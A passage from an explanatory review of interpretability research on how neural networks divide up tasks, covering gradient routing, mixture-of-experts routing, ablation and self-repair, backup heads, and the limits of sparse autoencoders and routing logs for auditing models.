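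Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and measured how much the parameters not reserved for Spanish learned from unlabeled Spanish text. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but current language models are far larger. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied gradient routing to models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Its method places the unwanted behavior in an adapter, a small set of weights added for fine-tuning. This may be easier than separating knowledge that a model acquires throughout its training.

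### Placed, or only tidier?

| Method | What determines which unit gets which job | Largest test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Training | 4.1 billion parameters | About 1 point on benchmarks, no saving from idle experts |
| Single-neuron experts | Training | 84 million parameters | Slightly higher perplexity |
| Split neurons | Training, or the designer if the features are known | Five-layer image classifier | More activations |
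| MoE-X | Training | 555 million parameters per token | Small and inconsistent |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Competing modules | Training | Small image classifiers | About 1 point of accuracy |
| Gradient routing and masking | The designer's labels | 32 billion parameters, in fine-tuning | 6% more computation in one test, worse general performance in others |

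Among the methods that rely on training alone, Monet comes closest to letting designers choose where a specialization goes, because researchers can find and delete many of the experts for a programming language. But they have to search for these experts after training, and some subjects have few. In Kong and colleagues' on-off task, the designers were able to place each group of inputs in chosen sub-neurons only because they had invented the features.

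Gradient routing lets a designer choose where in a network a capability forms, but it doesn't make the individual units there easier to interpret. The neurons that Shilov and colleagues reserved for biology could be as polysemantic as any others. Weight-sparse training produces circuits that people can follow, but it doesn't let the designer choose where they form.

Placement also has a limit that better training methods may not remove. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so a region that contains all of that knowledge must also contain some ordinary biology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a related trade-off. It adds a separate module for each restricted capability to every feed-forward layer, so that one model can replace five trained on differently filtered data. Letting data about a restricted capability also change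 the shared core made the model better at that capability, but switching off the module then removed less of it.

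## Does specialization make a network easier to audit?

Suppose a language model sometimes invents legal citations, and an auditor wants to know why. The auditor has to find the part of the network responsible, describe what it does, show that no other part does the same thing, and notice if any of this changes later. Specialization should make the part easier to find and describe, but another part may do the same sub-task, and further training may change both.

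### Finding the responsible part

Mixture-of-experts models seem to give an auditor a useful starting point, because the router's choices show which experts ran on each token. In OLMoE, this rules out 56 of the 64 experts in every layer for a given token. But the eight that ran may not matter equally, and routing statistics are poor predictors of which ones matter most.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four statistics that developers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often the router picks an expert. They examined five layers in each of three models. For each statistic and layer, they switched off the highest-ranked active expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one on each of 200 tokens, then compared the damage to the model's prediction. Switching off the higher-ranked expert did not reliably do more damage in any of the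 60 combinations. Even the weight that the router gave an expert on the token being tested predicted that expert's importance only weakly, and only in OLMoE's last layer.

Redundancy is one reason statistics can fail to pick out important experts, since a layer that can do without almost any of its experts has no important one to find. In five of OLMoE's first ten layers, Engmann and colleagues switched off the seven most heavily weighted of the eight active experts, one layer at a time, and the loss rose by less than 0.083 on average. In the last layer, switching off two experts raised it by 0.155. Elsewhere, importance can be very uneven. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports that removing one important expert lowered a model's accuracy about as much as removing the 70 least important ones.

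Auditors can get clearer results by switching off groups of neurons. Zhou and colleagues set the 10% of neurons that contributed most on computer code to zero in six models. Scores on two programming benchmarks fell to 0.4% or less, whereas removing the same number of neurons, chosen by a pruning method, kept scores within five points of the original. But some of the code neurons also contribute to other kinds of text, and the damage depends on the model. Removing the neurons for one kind of chat text cut Qwen3's score on a common-sense test from 70% to 51%, about what guessing would give, but cut Qwen3.5's only from 75% to 72%.

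### Forcing tokens onto another path

An auditor can also make an expert run where it normally wouldn't and see what the model does. *What MoE Routing Controls* describes such experiments on Qwen3-30B. To find the path for religion, the researchers took tokens such as "prayer" and "scripture", recorded each token's top expert in every layer, and kept the most common expert per layer. They then added a constant to the router scores of these experts, usually in 16 middle layers, while the model generated text. The router still chose the other seven experts in each layer. They did not edit the residual stream directly, so any change in the output had to start with the choice of experts and their routing weights. As a control, they forced tokens onto paths of randomly chosen experts.

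Some paths affect the form of the output. When the researchers forced a colon in Python code onto the path that colons take in clock times, the share of digits in the generated text rose from 9% to 79%. Forcing it onto a random path reduced the share to 2%.

Paths for topics had a much weaker effect. The researchers built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". It made English religion words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability stayed below 1%. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely as a random path did, but the generated text contained no more of them.

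The difference may arise because generating digits makes further digits more likely. Forcing only the first four tokens onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits to 60%. The researchers suggest that words about a topic don't have the same self-reinforcing effect.

These experiments also test whether a path's label is accurate. Of the paths for nine topics, those for religion and money had strong effects, the one for law had a weak effect, and the other six had no reliable effect. The path built from nature words made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. Words about a topic can therefore share a path even if that path does little to make the model write about the topic.

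The intervention was stronger than anything that happens in normal use, giving the forced expert about 96% of the router weight, compared with 42% for a typical top expert. At a weight closer to normal, forcing the religion experts still made religion words 3.45 times as likely, but the increase on a second list of religion words was not statistically significant. The effect also varied between models. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, religion words were a fifth as likely on the religion path as on a random one.

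Forcing the model to use a path shows what the path can do, but not whether the model depends on it. To test for dependence, the researchers removed a single expert on the religion path in cases where the router had chosen it without forcing. Removing this expert did not reliably lower the probability of religion words more than removing a comparable expert did. Either the expert contributed little, or other parts of the model compensated for its absence.

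### What labels and routing records leave out

A label can correctly describe which words a neuron affects without showing how the neuron contributes to the model's answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false. They looked for neurons and other directions that strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Others with equally clear labels had no effect or pushed against the correct verdict.

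Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature, from the weakest, that the information is present, to the strongest, which explains the network's computation. They note that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. Labels for whole experts can also be unreliable. Even RouterInterp's explanations often led to wrong predictions about when an expert would run.

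A routing record shows which experts ran, but not what information they received or what they did with it. For each token, the router in gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of the 32 experts in a layer. With 35,960 possible choices, the record holds at most about 15 bits per token in each layer. Each chosen expert receives all 2,880 numbers in the residual stream, including information that cannot affect the routing. The experts can therefore do quite different things with two tokens that have the same routing record.

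Records from many layers can still reveal a lot about the text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research in which patterns of expert use leaked information about users' queries. But an auditor usually has the text already and wants to know how the model turned it into an answer.

### Ruling out the rest of the network

It is harder to show that no other part does the same job. The obvious test is to switch off the part being studied, but later parts of the network often compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

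In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Later feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the answer's score, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

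To measure self-repair, researchers compare a part's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this compensation for many heads in the later layers of several model families, on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

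Some of this compensation occurs because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it scores the possible next tokens. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this. They add that self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation can still often separate important heads from unimportant ones.

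### Backups and counterweights

Backup heads can also compensate for heads that are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a known example in GPT-2 small. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying. The correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the other, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each separately and adding the effects.

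Gong and colleagues proved that measuring parts only one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant part. They therefore removed the three main heads and measured how much more each remaining head then mattered. If we pick one of the eight backups and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

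However, the auditor must already know the main heads. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives 487,344 possible sets of three, and current models are far larger.

Ahmad and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which the parts that seem to compensate for a removed one were active all along. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of an answer, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the first neuron, the second no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other neuron has taken over the first one's job.

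To test this, they weakened or reversed the signal in the main neurons by varying amounts. If a part switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay level and then jump. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 neurons and directions they tested changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of these were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example were also counterweights. But they chose the 81 for their clear labels and tested them on only one kind of task, so these results may not explain self-repair in general.

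The difference between a backup and a counterweight matters for an audit. A backup is a second part that can produce the behavior, so an auditor who overlooks it will wrongly conclude that removing the main part is enough to stop the behavior. A counterweight may only limit the behavior. Removing the main part has a surprisingly small effect in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from that result alone which one is present.

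Specialization does not solve this problem, because two heads can be perfectly specialized in the same task, such as copying names. Mixture-of-experts models may even have more potential backups, because if an auditor blocks one expert, the router can pick another that learned something similar. Some networks designed to be modular offer more assurance, because their developers reserve one part of the network and train the rest to work without it. An auditor still has to check what the rest has learned.

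### Noticing when the division changes

Routers make auditing easier in one way, because developers can record their choices with little extra computation while a model is in use. The highest probability that a router gives any expert may also help to detect unusual inputs. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages of web text, this probability was lower, on average, than for the original text. They attribute this to training, which aligns the router's weights with the main directions in which ordinary hidden states vary. Hidden states from scrambled text fit these directions less well, so the experts' scores are more even.

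This is far from a working alarm. Scrambled text is easy to recognize without looking inside the model, and an average difference over 16 passages doesn't show how often an alarm would be right about a single input. An auditor would be more interested in subtle changes, such as a fluent prompt that makes the model behave in a new way.

Recording how a model routes prompts is not enough, either, because routing can change once the model starts to answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also gave a model pairs of requests, such as to explain a concept in plain language and to explain it in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair. During the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and it was not possible to tell from the prompts which would happen.

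Further training can change what experts do, so old labels may no longer apply. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, continued the training of two models on a mixture of Hebrew and English. They scored each expert by

(*h* − *e*) / (*h* + *e*)

where *h* and *e* are the average probabilities that the router gives the expert on Hebrew and English text. They called an expert language-specific if the score was above 0.1 or below −0.1, which means that one probability is at least 22% higher than the other. The share of language-specific experts fell from 56% to 32% in Qwen3-30B and from 27% to under 1% in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano.

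Each layer has its own 128 experts, but the researchers calculated these percentages after averaging the scores of experts with the same number across all layers. Expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next, so the averages probably hide many language preferences. The drop still suggests that the two languages came to use more similar experts.

*AME-TS* (2026) reports that a measure of how consistently the router assigned inputs to experts fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 during fine-tuning of a standard mixture-of-experts model for forecasting time series.

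### Which changes a routing log would miss

An auditor who logs only how often each expert runs can miss such changes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, fine-tuned the Moonlight model with several methods and measured how each changed three things: how often each expert runs, which experts run on a given token, and which experts tend to run together. How often each expert ran changed by similar amounts under every method. But the choices for individual tokens and the groups of experts changed more when the researchers used a load-balancing loss than when they gently pulled the router toward its original behavior.

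The gentle pull also improved performance. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model scored 45.8% on mathematical tests with the pull, 31.9% with the load-balancing loss and 29.4% with neither. Developers may therefore be able to get both stable routing and good results, although the pull's advantage over using neither method depends on the model. Forcing tokens to use the original experts made performance much worse.

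Stable routing doesn't guarantee stable roles, because training can change an expert without changing which tokens it receives. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that barely affected routing but changed the experts' outputs more than the methods it was compared with. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) reports the opposite for reinforcement learning on a model that processes sound and text, where the router in the upper layers changed about three times as much as the experts did. An auditor therefore has to monitor both the router and the experts, and retest what important experts do after each round of training. When safety behavior depends on a few experts, an auditor can locate it more easily, but the model can also lose it more easily.

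### The auditor's tools have limited capacity too

The sparse autoencoders that auditors use to find features also have limited capacity, because their dictionaries are limited in size and only a few entries can be active at once. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that these limits can make the entries polysemantic, especially when features often occur together.

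For example, suppose "cup" is present without "left" on 5% of inputs, "left" without "cup" on 2%, and both on 10%. The dictionary has two entries, each either on or off.

| Dictionary entries | Most entries allowed at once | Average number of features rebuilt wrongly | Average number of active entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" and "left" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "cup" and "cup on the left" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
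| "cup" and "left" | 2 | 0 | 0.27 |

If only one entry can be active, separate entries miss one feature whenever both are present. The combined entry makes fewer errors and uses fewer active entries. Separate entries can avoid all errors, but only by using more active entries. In the first and third rows, the last two columns add up to 0.27, the average number of features present. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this holds for every monosemantic autoencoder in a simplified setting where the true features have perpendicular directions. A polysemantic autoencoder can do better, so training favors it.

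In one experiment, an autoencoder with three entries, two of which could be active at once, had to represent four features. Its entries started out nearly monosemantic but became mixtures of features as training reduced the error.

The combined entry in the example fails only when "left" appears without "cup". This could be a serious problem for an audit, because the autoencoder may also merge a worrying feature with a harmless one that usually appears alongside it. An auditor who relies on the autoencoder could then miss the rare cases where the worrying feature appears alone.

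A larger dictionary or more active entries would reduce the pressure to merge features, but auditors also need a way to tell whether the entries are monosemantic. Mencattini and colleagues derived a test for measures of monosemanticity. If an autoencoder is already as good as it can be, making its entries more monosemantic should require more active entries or larger errors, and a valid measure should show this tradeoff. They tested common measures on autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Google's Gemma. None clearly passed, and automatic explanations by a language model, among the most compute-intensive measures, did worse than much simpler ones.
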